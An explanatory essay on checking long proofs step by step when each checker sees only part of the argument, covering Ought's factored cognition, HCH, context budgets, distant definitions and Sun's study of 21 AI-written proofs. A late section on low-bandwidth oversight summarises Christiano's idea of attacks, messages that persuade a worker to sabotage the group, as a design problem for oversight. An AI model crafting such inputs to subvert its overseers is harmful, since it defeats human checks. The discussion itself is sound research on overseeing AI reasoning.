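# Checking reasoning steps that depend on distant definitions

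## What is a tree of checked steps, and why does each checker see only part of it?

Stepwise checking is a way to judge a long argument without any one reader having to read all of it. An organiser splits the argument into small inferences, gives each one to a separate reader with a little of the surrounding text, and accepts the argument if every reader approves. Researchers in artificial intelligence are particularly interested in the method because language models now write long proofs that people struggle to review, and because the models can themselves serve as the readers. A known weakness is that an inference on page 200 may depend on a definition from page one, so a reader who has only page 200 can reach the wrong verdict even if their reasoning is sound.

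### How a claim splits and how the verdicts combine

A step is one inference, consisting of a conclusion and the premises given for it. Suppose someone claims C and supports it with premises A and B. The checker, meaning the person or model that judges this one step, decides only whether C would follow if A and B were true, not whether A, B or C is true. A and B are each the conclusion of another step, which goes to another checker, and the splitting continues until it reaches statements that need no further argument, such as axioms or quotations from a source. The steps form a tree with C, its root, at the top.

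Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, asked judges this kind of question in an experiment on claims about film reviews: how probable is the root claim, assuming that every subclaim is true? Ought combined the answers with a "weakest-link" rule, under which one step that looks invalid is enough to reject the entire tree. If the statements at the bottom are true and every step is valid, then the statements at each level above are also true, up to the root. One invalid step removes that guarantee for everything above it, though the root claim may still be true, just as a theorem can be true even if a proof of it is wrong.

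Each checker assumes that its step's premises are true, so a step can pass even when it rests on something false. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) first has a model judge each step using only its premises, then follows the links between steps in a separate pass to mark those whose logic is sound but whose premises are faulty. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) judges a step only after its premises have passed, and normally stops at the first failure.

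Requiring every step to pass makes small error rates matter. If an argument has 100 valid steps, and each checker wrongly fails a valid step one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that the whole argument passes is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, faced the same arithmetic in a task where models carry out steps instead of checking them: the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with over a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh call to the model, with only the information that the move required, and sampled answers until one of them led by k votes. If a single call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong calls agree with one another, the winning answer is right with probability

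1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in a hundred million times. By the same formula, the vote favors the wrong answer when p falls below one half. At p = 0.4 and k = 4, the right answer wins about one time in six. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from checker to checker, but checkers who all lack the page with a distant definition will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them only makes the wrong verdict look better supported.

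One could also check only a sample of the steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol of local checks, which needs a way to break the claim into checks and a rule for deciding when enough of them have passed. It bounds the risk of passing a false claim by, for example, choosing at random among the requirements that the claim must meet. Sampling suits claims that fail in many places when they are false, but it suits proofs rather badly. If one step in a 100-step proof is invalid, a random sample has to cover 95 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of including the invalid one.

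### Factored cognition and HCH

Limiting what each participant sees owes much to earlier work on answering questions. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a project to find out whether people can solve hard problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. It starts with a thought experiment about a person who has a computer and fifteen minutes to answer a question. If that person can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes, they can answer a wider range of questions. If each copy can delegate in the same way, there are 10,000 assistants at the second level and a million at the third.

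HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's idealised version of this process. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to other people, who can put subquestions of their own in the same way, and so on down. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* presents HCH as the limiting case, with no bound on the number of calls to human workers. Nobody could run it, but it is a way of asking what careful people could work out in principle if each did only a short piece of the thinking.

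HCH produces answers, while a checker judges someone else's argument, but the structure is the same. Each answer in the tree is a conclusion, and the answers to its subquestions are its premises. Ought (2019) made this shift in its experiments, from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of experts' work.

Ought limited what each participant saw partly for the sake of machine learning. It wanted to train models to deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. When someone has seen only one page, the record is a complete training example, with the page as input and the action as output, whereas someone who has spent a month on a problem relies on much that was never recorded. For the same reason, the taxonomy would limit the visible part of each worker's page to a fixed, finite size. This argument is somewhat dated,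 since developers now also train models by rewarding them for the outcome of long tasks.

The argument that splitting a proof lets checkers work in parallel has held up better. Each checker assumes the premises of its step, so none has to wait for another. A thousand steps at fifteen minutes each would take one reader 250 hours, but a thousand readers could finish them in fifteen minutes. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical system built on this principle, in which three to nine model "workers" prove small results at the same time and a separate verifier checks each result before it enters a common record. An earlier system, Rethlas, kept everything in a single document, so every worker had to work with the whole document and several workers could not easily edit it at once.

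Small steps also make an argument easier to audit. A failed check points to a short piece of text, and Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, note that an author can repair that part without rewriting the rest. Anyone who doubts a verdict can repeat the check, because everything the checker saw is saved.

Ought acknowledged that each person in the tree may act sensibly on the text in front of them, make no mistake that anyone could see locally, and still contribute to a failure, because nobody can see the whole.

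### How much a checker can take in

The context of a judgement is all the text a checker receives besides the step itself. Its size is subject to limits of quite different kinds.

The simplest reason each checker sees only part of the tree is that it can read only a limited amount of text. In the experiments that Ought reported in 2019, judges could read 650 characters, roughly a hundred words. A language model has a context window, a maximum input length set by its makers, which is usually far larger but still finite.

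Time also limits how much a checker can read. At 250 words a minute, a person with fifteen minutes can read fewer than 4,000 words, with no time left to think about them. Models read much faster, but every extra page costs money, and checking a long argument takes thousands of model calls.

The least visible limit is how much of its input a checker can use well. Barkallah and colleagues use the term "context rot" for the decline in a language model's performance as its input grows. Liu and colleagues hold that a model reasons most reliably over a short, relevant context and that unrelated content interferes. Their results fit this view but don't isolate the effect of context. On one open problem about matroids (combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence), Rethlas failed in three runs, while Danus succeeded with the same kind of worker and the same verifier. But Danus also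 had seven workers running in parallel and another model directing them.

These limits differ in practice. A model may be able to load a whole book and read it in seconds but still overlook the one sentence that matters. The context budget, the most text that one checker may read for one judgement, must therefore stay within the lowest limit. Whether a small budget is enough depends on the argument. An argument has context locality to the extent that a checker can judge each of its steps correctly from a small context.

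Choosing that context can also go wrong. Fang and colleagues contrast a minimal context, which contains only a step's direct premises, with an inclusive one, which contains everything that has already passed. The minimal context distracts the checker less, but somebody has to identify the premises correctly, which is hard in loosely written prose. The inclusive context is less likely to leave out a premise, but it contains much that the checker does not need.

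### Trees and graphs

In a tree, each statement supports exactly one statement above it. Real arguments rarely have this shape, because an author proves a lemma once and then cites it in many places. Arrows drawn from each result to every result that uses it form a directed acyclic graph. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so no statement helps to prove itself. In the matroid problem, Danus's record held 3,157 facts, only 664 of which supported the final theorem. The facts were joined by 8,616 links, compared with 3,156 in a tree of the same size, and chains of dependency were up to 54 facts deep.

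Any such graph can be turned into a tree by copying each shared result, with all of its support, into every place that uses it. The tree can be much larger than the graph. For example, a column of eleven statements, each of which uses the one below it twice, becomes a tree of 2,047 statements. HCH has this tree form because every subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the arrangement, even if another copy elsewhere is working on the same question. Saving answers and reusing them would remove the repetition.

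Links between results don't record every assumption a step depends on. An author who opens a section with "let S be a vector space" expects the reader to remember it for the rest of the section, and no later step will cite it. Barkallah and colleagues therefore keep a hierarchy of scope separate from their graph of which results use which. The scope of an assumption or definition is the part of the argument in which it is in force. *FaithSieve* (2026) similarly attaches to every point in a proof the current goal and all the assumptions accumulated on the way there. Conventions, the rules for reading words and symbols, are harder to track because an author may state one only once, on the first page, or never state it at all.

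### What goes wrong without page one

A ring, for example, is a set whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply under most of the familiar laws of arithmetic. The integers are a ring. So are the two-by-two matrices, although for two matrices A and B, AB may differ from BA.

Suppose a long proof states on page one that "all rings are commutative", which means that the order of multiplication never matters in the rings under discussion. Much later, with a and b in a ring R, the proof concludes, "so ab = ba". The step is valid, but a checker that can't see page one makes a false rejection, because the order of multiplication can matter in other rings, such as rings of matrices.

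Now suppose that page one instead allows rings without an identity (an element 1 such that 1·a = a·1 = a for every a). The even integers are one such ring. A much later step, "take the identity of R", is then invalid because R may not have one. But many textbooks require every ring to have an identity, and a checker who assumes that definition will pass the step, which is a false acceptance.

The second error is the more dangerous. A rejection gives somebody a reason to look again, and the missing sentence may then turn up. After a false acceptance nobody has any reason to look, since the checker never sensed that anything was missing. Ought accordingly cared most about avoiding false acceptances, which it called false positives. (Readers who compare the literature should take care here. For Barkallah and colleagues a "positive" is a proof that contains an error, so their false positives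 are false rejections.)

Recent work has found errors similar to both of these. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model check 21 research-level proofs step by step and accept a proof only if every step passed. The model rejected all ten invalid proofs, including two that a model had accepted when judging each proof as a whole, but it also failed to verify three valid ones. Twenty-one proofs are too few to give reliable error rates. In one of the three valid proofs, the experts assumed that a certain group was linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), as specialists in that field always do. The model applied only the general definition, which does not imply linearity, and did not add the assumption. The proof never stated this convention, so showing the model more of the text would not have supplied it.

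The opposite error occurred in one of the Danus projects. Mathematicians use the word "nilpotent" inconsistently, and a paper the system relied on defined it wrongly. The verifier treats published references as correct, so it passed a proof with one step affected by the mistake. Human experts found the error when they read the finished manuscript, and fixing it removed 23 facts from the record.

Giving every checker page one would fix both ring errors, but it raises two questions that are central to the method. How much context does each checker need to judge a step correctly? And how much longer does the whole argument get when every step comes with its context? Putting a single page of conventions in front of each of 3,000 steps adds 3,000 pages of reading, and in a long argument the list of definitions grows past one page.

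## What can a step depend on that lies far away?

A reasoning step can depend on a definition from page one without repeating it. It may also depend on an assumption that holds for only three paragraphs, the exact wording of a lemma, or a convention that specialists never write down. These dependencies differ in how easily someone can find the missing material and give it to the checker, and in the error that tends to result when nobody does.

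A checker who sees a familiar word without its definition will usually assume the familiar meaning. The checker can then accept an invalid step by assuming more than the author established, as with the ring that might lack an identity, or reject a valid step by assuming less, as with the commutative rings.

### Definitions, notation and earlier results

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems ten questions from its contributors' unpublished research, with solutions added later. One question, by Daniel Spielman, concerns "ε-light" sets of vertices in a graph. A checker who has not seen his definition cannot guess it, and will probably ask what the term means or reject any step that depends on it. At worst, this causes a false rejection that is easy to repair. Spielman remarks that he might have called the property "spectral independence" if that name were not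 already in use. A checker without his definition could then have used the existing one, without seeing any reason to ask.

Another of the questions asks for a "nontrivial" Markov chain (a process that moves at random from state to state) with a given long-run distribution. The formula for that distribution uses certain polynomials, and the author defines "nontrivial" to exclude any chain that uses them in its transition probabilities. Suppose someone proposes a chain that picks each new state directly from the target distribution. The definition excludes this chain because its transition probabilities use the polynomials, but a checker without the definition may well accept it, since it has the right long-run behavior and its formula looks complicated. Ordinary words with a special definition tend to cause false acceptances like this one, whereas false rejections tend to come from coined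 words.

Notation works much like vocabulary. In Johannes Brust and Tamara Kolda's solution to one question, an asterisk between two matrices means entry-by-entry multiplication, so A * B always equals B * A. A checker who reads the asterisk as ordinary matrix multiplication, where the order matters, will reject that equation. In Joe Kileel's solution to a different question, an asterisk stands for an entry copied from another matrix. Misread notation often produces an expression that makes no sense, which the checker notices, so false rejection is probably the more common error. But if an author means ordinary multiplication and the checker assumes the entry-by-entry kind, the checker will wrongly accept the same equation.

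A step can also depend on exactly how much an earlier result proved. Spielman's proof builds a set by adding one vertex at a time, and each new vertex must meet two conditions. One lemma shows that more than half of the remaining vertices meet the first condition, and another shows that at least half meet the second, so at least one vertex meets both. With ten vertices left, at least six meet the first condition and at least five meet the second, so the two groups must overlap. If a summary weakens "more than half" to "at least half", the groups could be two sets of five with no vertex in common, and a careful checker will reject a valid step.

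A summary can also make a theorem too strong. This may be the more likely mistake, because people who shorten a theorem tend to drop its conditions ("for large n", "if the graph is connected"). The checker then accepts steps that the original theorem does not support. Sending the theorem word for word avoids both errors but uses more of the context budget.

### Assumptions that expire

Sun points out that a lemma proved inside a case can stop holding once the assumption that opened the case is dropped. Suppose a proof about a whole number n treats even and odd values separately, and shows in the even case that n² is divisible by 4. A step in the odd case that cites this result is invalid, but a checker who sees the result without the words "assuming n is even" will accept it.

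Leaving out the assumption can also make a valid step look wrong. In the case where n is even, the author may write "so n/2 is a whole number". A checker who does not know that n is even will reject the step. Proofs by contradiction cause a similar problem, because the author deliberately assumes something false and draws absurd conclusions from it. To judge such a step, a checker has to know which assumptions currently apply as well as which results the author cites.

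### Outside theorems and unwritten conventions

A step may depend on something outside the argument, such as a theorem from another paper. A checker who doesn't know the theorem may reject a valid step that uses it. Accepting an invalid step is the greater danger, since an invented theorem can sound just like a real one.

In one attempt at the *First Proof* questions, for example, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia relied on the Euler characteristic, a number that topologists assign to a space (for a polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces). When one finite space covers another k times over, its Euler characteristic is k times as large. Aletheia asserted a version of this rule for infinite spaces, where it can fail, and used it to derive a contradiction. Applying a true theorem to a case that does not meet its conditions can invalidate a proof in the same way.

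An outside theorem has no step of its own in the tree, so it gets checked only if somebody checks it where the author uses it. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated proving in theoretical computer science, each problem comes with its definitions, assumptions, notation and setting, while a separate library holds earlier papers that a proof may cite. *TCSAlgBench* calls these problem statements self-contained, but a checker would still need the library to judge a proof that cites a paper in it.

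Unwritten conventions are the hardest dependencies to supply, because they can't be found by searching the argument. They mostly cause false rejections, since authors tend to leave out the conventions that make their own steps valid. They can also cause false acceptances when the author and checker follow different conventions. Someone who counts zero as a natural number might write "n is a natural number, so 1/n is at most 1". The step is invalid because n could be zero, but a checker that assumes natural numbers start at one will accept it.

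### Sun's account of a valid step

Sun sorts everything that a step uses into three sets. The local context, Γ, contains statements from the proof itself, such as definitions, hypotheses and earlier results. The global knowledge, Σ, contains non-trivial statements from outside it. The background theory, T, covers the logic and routine calculation that mathematicians leave out, such as 2 × 2 = 4. A step with conclusion C is valid if there are sets for which

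Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T C.

The local context and the global knowledge together entail C, with the background theory supplying the routine moves. The entailment is informal, so it has to satisfy a careful mathematician but not a formal proof checker. Every statement in the sets must be sound, and those in Γ must still be in force at that point in the proof. Each set contains only what the step requires, so together the three are the smallest context from which a checker could judge the step.

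Sun illustrates the scheme with the classic proof that √2 is irrational, split into fifteen steps. Step 2 introduces integers a and b with √2 = a/b. Step 7 concludes that a is even because a² is even. Its local context is that a² is even and that a is an integer, and its global knowledge is the rule that an integer with an even square is even. Step 7 doesn't restate that a is an integer, which comes from step 2. The inference fails without that fact, because √2 has an even square, 2, but is not an even integer. Step 9 substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² to get 2b² = 4k². It needs the two equations and some arithmetic, but no outside theorem.

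Definitions, notation, earlier results and scoped assumptions belong in Γ, and outside theorems belong in Σ. Conventions are harder to place because Sun allows Γ to contain unstated facts that a reader can infer from the context, but also counts the consensus of a field as part of Σ. Once someone has identified a convention, it can be placed in Γ or Σ, but the scheme has no procedure for discovering that a step depends on one.

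Aletheia's false rule shows why the sets of dependencies also need checking. Sun wrote out the step with all its dependencies, and the deduction from them was sound. The step was invalid only because one statement in Σ, the rule about infinite spaces, was false.

### A test on 21 research proofs

To test the scheme, Sun built an agent from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, running in OpenAI's Codex software. The agent splits a proof into steps, marks every step "open", then expands each one in detail and lists its three sets. It may mark a step "verified" only if every outside statement has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step "flawed", it must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, which it then re-examines. The agent rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five attempts in a row, so it can reject a valid proof just because it cannot find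 support for one step.

Because the agent can see the whole proof and search the web, the test provides little evidence about checkers that cannot see a distant definition. It is better evidence about whether requiring a checker to name every dependency improves its performance, and about which dependencies the checker still lacks when it has the full text.

All 21 proofs are AI-generated answers to the *First Proof* questions. Of the eleven valid proofs, nine came from Aletheia and two from OpenAI. Of the ten invalid ones, Sun selected eight using the question-setters' critiques of early model attempts, one came from OpenAI, and the last is 7A, the Aletheia proof with the false rule. A method had to reject each invalid proof and locate an actual error in it. Sun ran the agent and three simpler methods three times each. The averages were as follows.

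| Method | Valid proofs it accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs it rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The sentence-by-sentence method is the most informative comparison because it used the same model and much the same instructions as the agent, including the second look at suspected flaws, but the model wrote prose comments instead of a list of dependencies. Its total matched the agent's, so most of the improvement over whole-proof checking came from working in small pieces. Listing the dependencies led to one fewer false acceptance and one more false rejection.

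The sentence-by-sentence method accepted only one invalid proof, 7A, so the agent's advantage rests on a single proof. Sun cut that proof down to the part with the false rule, added an assumption whose absence might have distracted the agent, and ran the agent ten more times. It rejected the proof nine times and accepted it once. If the agent accepts 7A one time in ten, it still has about a 73 per cent chance of rejecting it in three runs out of three. The agent's perfect score on invalid proofs therefore does not show that it always catches this error.

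In those extra runs the agent also gave a poor reason for its correct verdict that the step was flawed. It objected that the false rule contradicted earlier statements. But the step was part of a proof by contradiction, where the author is trying to reach a contradiction, so the same objection could lead the agent to reject a valid proof.

The small sample adds to the doubt, because a checker that wrongly accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still have about a one in eighteen chance of rejecting ten in a row. The labels are also less certain than Sun suggests in calling them unambiguous. The *First Proof* organisers state in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they did not grade the solutions to the first batch, so the labels come from several sources, including online discussions among mathematicians. One of the proofs labelled valid answers Problem 8, and Feng (2026) reports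 in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the experts were not unanimous on that problem.

Barkallah and colleagues later used more reliable labels. From 39 solutions to the second batch of questions, they kept the 16 on which all the referees agreed, and they recorded 24 specific errors from the referees' reports. Only three of those 16 proofs are correct, however, so the set gives little evidence about how often unwritten conventions cause false rejections.

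Leakage is also a problem, because the questions, solutions and expert comments were all public. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned *First Proof*, which guards against a model looking up the answer during a run but not against what it may have learned in training. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, it judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from the public material. That may be true, but GPT-5.4 may have learned from it too, and Gemini may simply be better at this task.

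### Three valid proofs that failed

Sun attributes all three of the agent's false rejections to unwritten conventions.

The convention about linear groups affected the Aletheia proof called 7B, an answer to Question 7. The official solution by Sylvain Cappell, Shmuel Weinberger and M. Yan suggests why linearity matters. In a brief parenthesis, they reduce the problem to a group with a torsion-free subgroup of finite index. (In a torsion-free group, only the identity can give the identity when multiplied by itself some number of times.) Selberg's lemma guarantees that such a subgroup exists for linear groups of the kind in question, but without linearity there may not be one. The convention thus supplies a fact that the official argument needs, although the word "linear" does not appear in the question.

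Sun then gave the agent the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, and the agent verified 7B. Besides inserting the assumption, it had to split a step that combined two claims, find support for each, and withdraw an objection after realising that the theorem it had cited against the proof concerned a different construction. Because the agent received both the assumption and the sketch, the result does not show whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

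The other two failures, 10A and 10B, concern a matrix that Question 10 describes as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, as in the two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the bottom right corner. Both proofs divide by diagonal entries, which is impossible if a diagonal entry is zero. Sun explains that experts expect matrices of this type to have strictly positive diagonals in practice, and treats the agent's objection as "pedantic hyper-rigor".

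That judgement seems a little harsh on the agent. Brust and Kolda's official solution adds a small positive quantity to the diagonal of the system they solve, so the division in their method is safe even when the original matrix has zeros there. The official method therefore doesn't need the convention that the two Aletheia proofs relied on. Experts may reasonably call those proofs valid, but a checker can reasonably ask for the missing condition, which an author could supply in one sentence.

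### When the premise list is complete

A word can mislead a checker even in school arithmetic, when the checker can see every premise. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT number the facts in a question and cite the ones it used at each step. A checker then saw only the step and the cited facts, which generally made the checking more accurate.

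Such a list makes some missing dependencies easy to spot. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, and the checker rejected the step. Adding the first fact to the list would fix the step. The method lets a step use common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days, without listing it.

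The list did not help with the following problem. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her father gives her 27 pennies, and her mother gives her 19. How many pennies does she have now? The expected answer is the number of penny coins, 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. ChatGPT instead treated a penny as a unit of money. It converted the quarters into 250 pennies and concluded that Melanie had started with 267.

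The step cited the right fact, its arithmetic was correct, and a quarter is worth 25 pennies, so the checker passed it. The later steps repeated the misreading. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect such errors. The checker lacked a statement that a penny, in this problem, is a coin. Another premise from the problem would not necessarily have helped, because the checker already had the sentence containing the word "pennies".

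## How do HCH and similar schemes get context to a checker?

The checker who passed the penny calculation had the right sentence but misunderstood one word in it. More often, the checker lacks text that exists somewhere in the tree, and the difficulty is getting it to them. Ought's taxonomy describes several channels through which workers in a tree can pass information. Ought was thinking of people who answer questions, but checkers can use the same channels. The worker who hands out a question is the parent of the worker who receives it, and the worker at the top is the root.

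In plain HCH, a worker sends a helper a question, gets an answer, and can't consult that helper again. A bounded version, which people could run, gives the root a fixed number of calls to human workers. Each worker can allot some of those calls to a subquestion and gets back any that go unused. Christiano's strong HCH keeps helpers available after they answer, so a worker can ask them follow-up questions. It also lets messages contain references to data or to other helpers.

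### Writing the context into the question

The simplest way is for the parent to write the definitions into the question it gives the child, which takes up the parent's time and part of the child's context budget. Ought points out that a tree that passed context only through questions could not even sort a list of a million items, because the list would not fit in the first worker's question.

The parent also has to choose what to include before the child starts. Suppose a parent asks whether every element of a ring R has some property, and defines that property. The child later wants to use the identity of R but can't tell whether R has one, because nothing in the question suggested to the parent that this would matter. To foresee everything the child would use, the parent would have to work through much of the question, which delegating was meant to avoid.

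Choosing context is easier when the argument is already finished, since the step exists before anyone checks it. An organiser can search the step for defined terms and attach their definitions. This search misses dependencies that the wording doesn't mention, such as the assumption that n is even, which "so n/2 is a whole number" relies on. And if a checker finds a step too hard and splits it into smaller ones, nobody has seen those smaller steps yet, so whoever chooses their context has to guess again.

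Depth makes this worse, because a definition from the root that matters only at level ten has to pass through ten hand-overs, most of them between workers who don't need it. If each parent passes it on 95 per cent of the time, it arrives with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Some parents will also reword it, and may change "more than half" to "at least half".

### Inheriting everything above

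An organiser can give each child all the text on the path from the root, so that the parent doesn't have to choose what to pass down. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), suggested passing down "the whole stack trace so far", a programmer's term for the list of unfinished calls. A worker who sees that list can notice if A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. The path also tends to contain the right assumptions. If the tree follows the structure of the proof, a worker checking a step in the odd case sees "n is odd" but not what the author proved for even n. Barkallah and colleagues rely on a similar rule of scope in the proofs they rewrite.

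The context a checker inherits grows with depth. Suppose the root sets 300 tokens of definitions (a token is the unit in which language models read text, roughly three quarters of an English word), each level below adds 150, and a checker's context budget is 1,000. A checker at level n inherits 300 + 150n tokens. That is 900 tokens at level four and 1,050 at level five, so level four is the deepest that fits. A budget of 2,000 tokens would only move the limit to level eleven.

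Beyond that depth, somebody has to cut the text, so the parent's problem of choosing what to include returns. A program that drops the oldest text first would drop the root's definitions, and most of the argument probably depends on them.

Inheritance also leaves out everything in other branches of the tree. If an author introduces a definition while proving one lemma and reuses it to prove another, the second lemma's branch never inherits it. Vaniver notes that communication in such a tree runs mainly up and down, so different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times.

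### Sending references

Ought handles the problem of size with pointers, which are short markers that each stand for a piece of text. A child who receives the question "what is #1 times 5019?" can open #1 to see the number, or pass the marker on to someone else without looking. A parent can therefore forward a definition without reading it or judging whether the child will need it. The child decides whether to open it after starting work, when they can better tell if they need it.

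In the same example, a checker at level five has six blocks of definitions above it, one from the root and one from each level below the root. Six references of 10 tokens each take up 60 tokens. Opening two of the 150-token blocks brings the total to 360, or 510 if one of the two is the root's longer block. Opening all six would use 1,110 tokens, slightly more than inheriting the text outright, so references save much space only when a checker can leave most of them closed.

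| Level | Tokens if the checker inherits everything | Tokens with references and two 150-token blocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 900 | 350 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 360 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 510 |
| 69 | 10,650 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the list of references itself uses up the budget. These figures assume that two blocks are enough and that the checker opens the right two. Ten tokens leave room for a label of about seven words. With only a number for each block, the checker has no reason to open one rather than another. But if it sees a label such as "definition of ring", it may decide that it doesn't need to look. If so, it assumes that R has an identity and wrongly accepts the step despite the reference.

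An organiser could guard against this by hiding the familiar word. If the step reads "R is a #4; take the identity of R", the checker can't fill in a textbook meaning and has to open #4. If a checker can judge a step without opening a reference, the verdict should hold whatever the reference stands for. Ought uses this to save labour, since a response that a worker chose without seeing the hidden text can be reused for any other text in its place. It also protects checkers against false acceptance. The drawbacks are that the step becomes unpleasant to read and that an expert on rings can't apply any of their knowledge until they open #4.

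The text behind a marker also has to stay the same. Ought prefers data that nobody can alter in place, because otherwise an edit in one part of the tree could change the work in a distant part without going through the parent.

### Asking the parent

In strong HCH, a child can ask the parent what a question means. Ought gives the example of a child asking which unit of measurement would be most useful. The exchange uses very little of the context budget, but it requires extra calls and makes the child wait, so the tree loses some of the speed gained by checking every step at once.

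The person who answers may also know less than the parent did. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it later, so Ought would give the follow-up to another worker, who reads the parent's workspace (the page of questions, replies and notes so far). That worker can pass on what the parent wrote down, but can supply a convention the parent knew and didn't record only if they happen to know it too.

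If the workspace doesn't contain the answer either, the question has to go up another level. A definition at the root may then be ten questions and ten replies away from a checker at level ten. Ought describes a shortcut called reflection, a command that turns the entire tree, possibly including the worker's ancestors, into data that further workers can search. Ought has doubts about how well this would work, because searching and understanding a large tree in small pieces may be as hard as the problem reflection is meant to solve.

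A child also has to suspect that something is missing before it asks. A checker will ask about "ε-light", but probably not about "identity".

### Leaving notes for the next worker

Workers can also take turns on one problem. Ought calls this iteration, and for three turns writes it as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

Here H is a worker with fifteen minutes, x is the problem, and the number is how many calls remain. The innermost worker goes first with a blank note, and each later worker receives the previous one's partial answer. Checkers who read a proof in order could use such notes to keep a running list of the definitions and assumptions in force.

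Each worker has to read and update the list within the fifteen minutes. If they spend up to five minutes reading at 250 words a minute, the list can hold at most 1,250 words. In a long proof, a worker will eventually have to delete an entry without having seen the later pages where it might matter. Iteration also rules out parallel work.

A mistake in the notes reaches every later worker, and workers who have only the notes can't compare the entry with the original. Ought handles mistakes in finished work by keeping every workspace open for improvement. When someone changes a question or an answer, the system marks the workspaces connected to it as stale, and another worker revisits them. If someone corrected a definition, workers would then recheck the steps that received it.

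### High- and low-bandwidth oversight

These channels all work most naturally when a checker can read ordinary paragraphs. People who discuss Christiano's approach call this high-bandwidth oversight. A worker has between fifteen minutes and a day, and looks at as much of the material as that time allows. Under low-bandwidth oversight, a worker is allowed to see only inputs from a set small enough for someone to examine in advance, and passes everything else along unread.

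The narrower version is meant to improve security. *Universality and security amplification*, an essay by Christiano, defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a worker stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument that persuades the worker to sabotage the group. Voting doesn't help, because copies of the same person would all fall for the same attack. Christiano hopes to divide every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He estimates that one person, writing a query every 30 seconds, could test about 200,000 in a year. With ten people and some deliberate searching for attacks, he thinks a test equivalent to 10^8 random queries is feasible. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries and quite unsafe with 10^30.

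Those amounts of text are too small to hold a useful definition of a ring. Two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10^8 possible inputs, and eight words give 10^32.

There is a further conflict between context and security. Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process produces Q. Half of the time, this process picks a random query and then a random one of its subqueries. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it is relatively probable and therefore simple. If each query has N subqueries, a subquery comes out simpler than its parent provided that no possible parent has more than 1/(2N) of the probability that they all have together. With N = 16, the subquery has to discard about five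 bits of information about the parent, since log₂ 32 = 5.

Because full inheritance discards nothing, the child's text contains the parent's question. There is then only one possible parent, and the calculation gives no reason to expect the pieces to become simpler. Christiano is sure that his definition of complexity is not the right one, but the conflict between providing context and simplifying the pieces would probably remain under a better one, because text that specifies what a step means usually also reveals which argument the step came from.

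His method for keeping inputs small is meta-execution, which replaces a single worker with a tree of workers who see the question only as a pointer. In Ought's example, a worker who opens the pointer sees "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". The word is made of letters behind further pointers. In principle, the workers can deal with a question that none of them has read. Meta-execution needs many calls to make what used to be one judgement, and it loses any skill that people can use only on a whole passage.

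Christiano illustrates the loss with translation, an example he credits to Wei Dai. Someone may be able to translate a French sentence but not explain how, so they can't divide the skill among workers who each see a fragment. After enough division, the group may know no French and can only advise consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this "impoverished overseer" as long as the group can still learn from outside sources, including human experts. That is a serious concession for checkers, because the specialists who took a group to be linear, without the proof saying so, were using knowledge of this kind. An outside expert could supply it, but only after reading enough of the proof to recognise what sort of group it concerns, which exposes the expert to whatever else the text contains. Christiano grants that consulting outside sources involves such a trade-off.

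### Knowledge that waits for its cue

A more general objection applies even to checkers who can read whole pages. Someone who read on page one that these rings need not have an identity may not think about it for the next 199 pages, then stop at "take the identity of R" because the sentence reminds them, without anyone asking whether R has one. On this view, understanding consists largely of background knowledge that stays unused until something triggers it, and a tree has nowhere to keep that knowledge. In plain HCH, the worker who read page one has reported and finished before the relevant sentence comes up. A longer report would not help much, because its writer can't anticipate every later sentence to which page one might matter.

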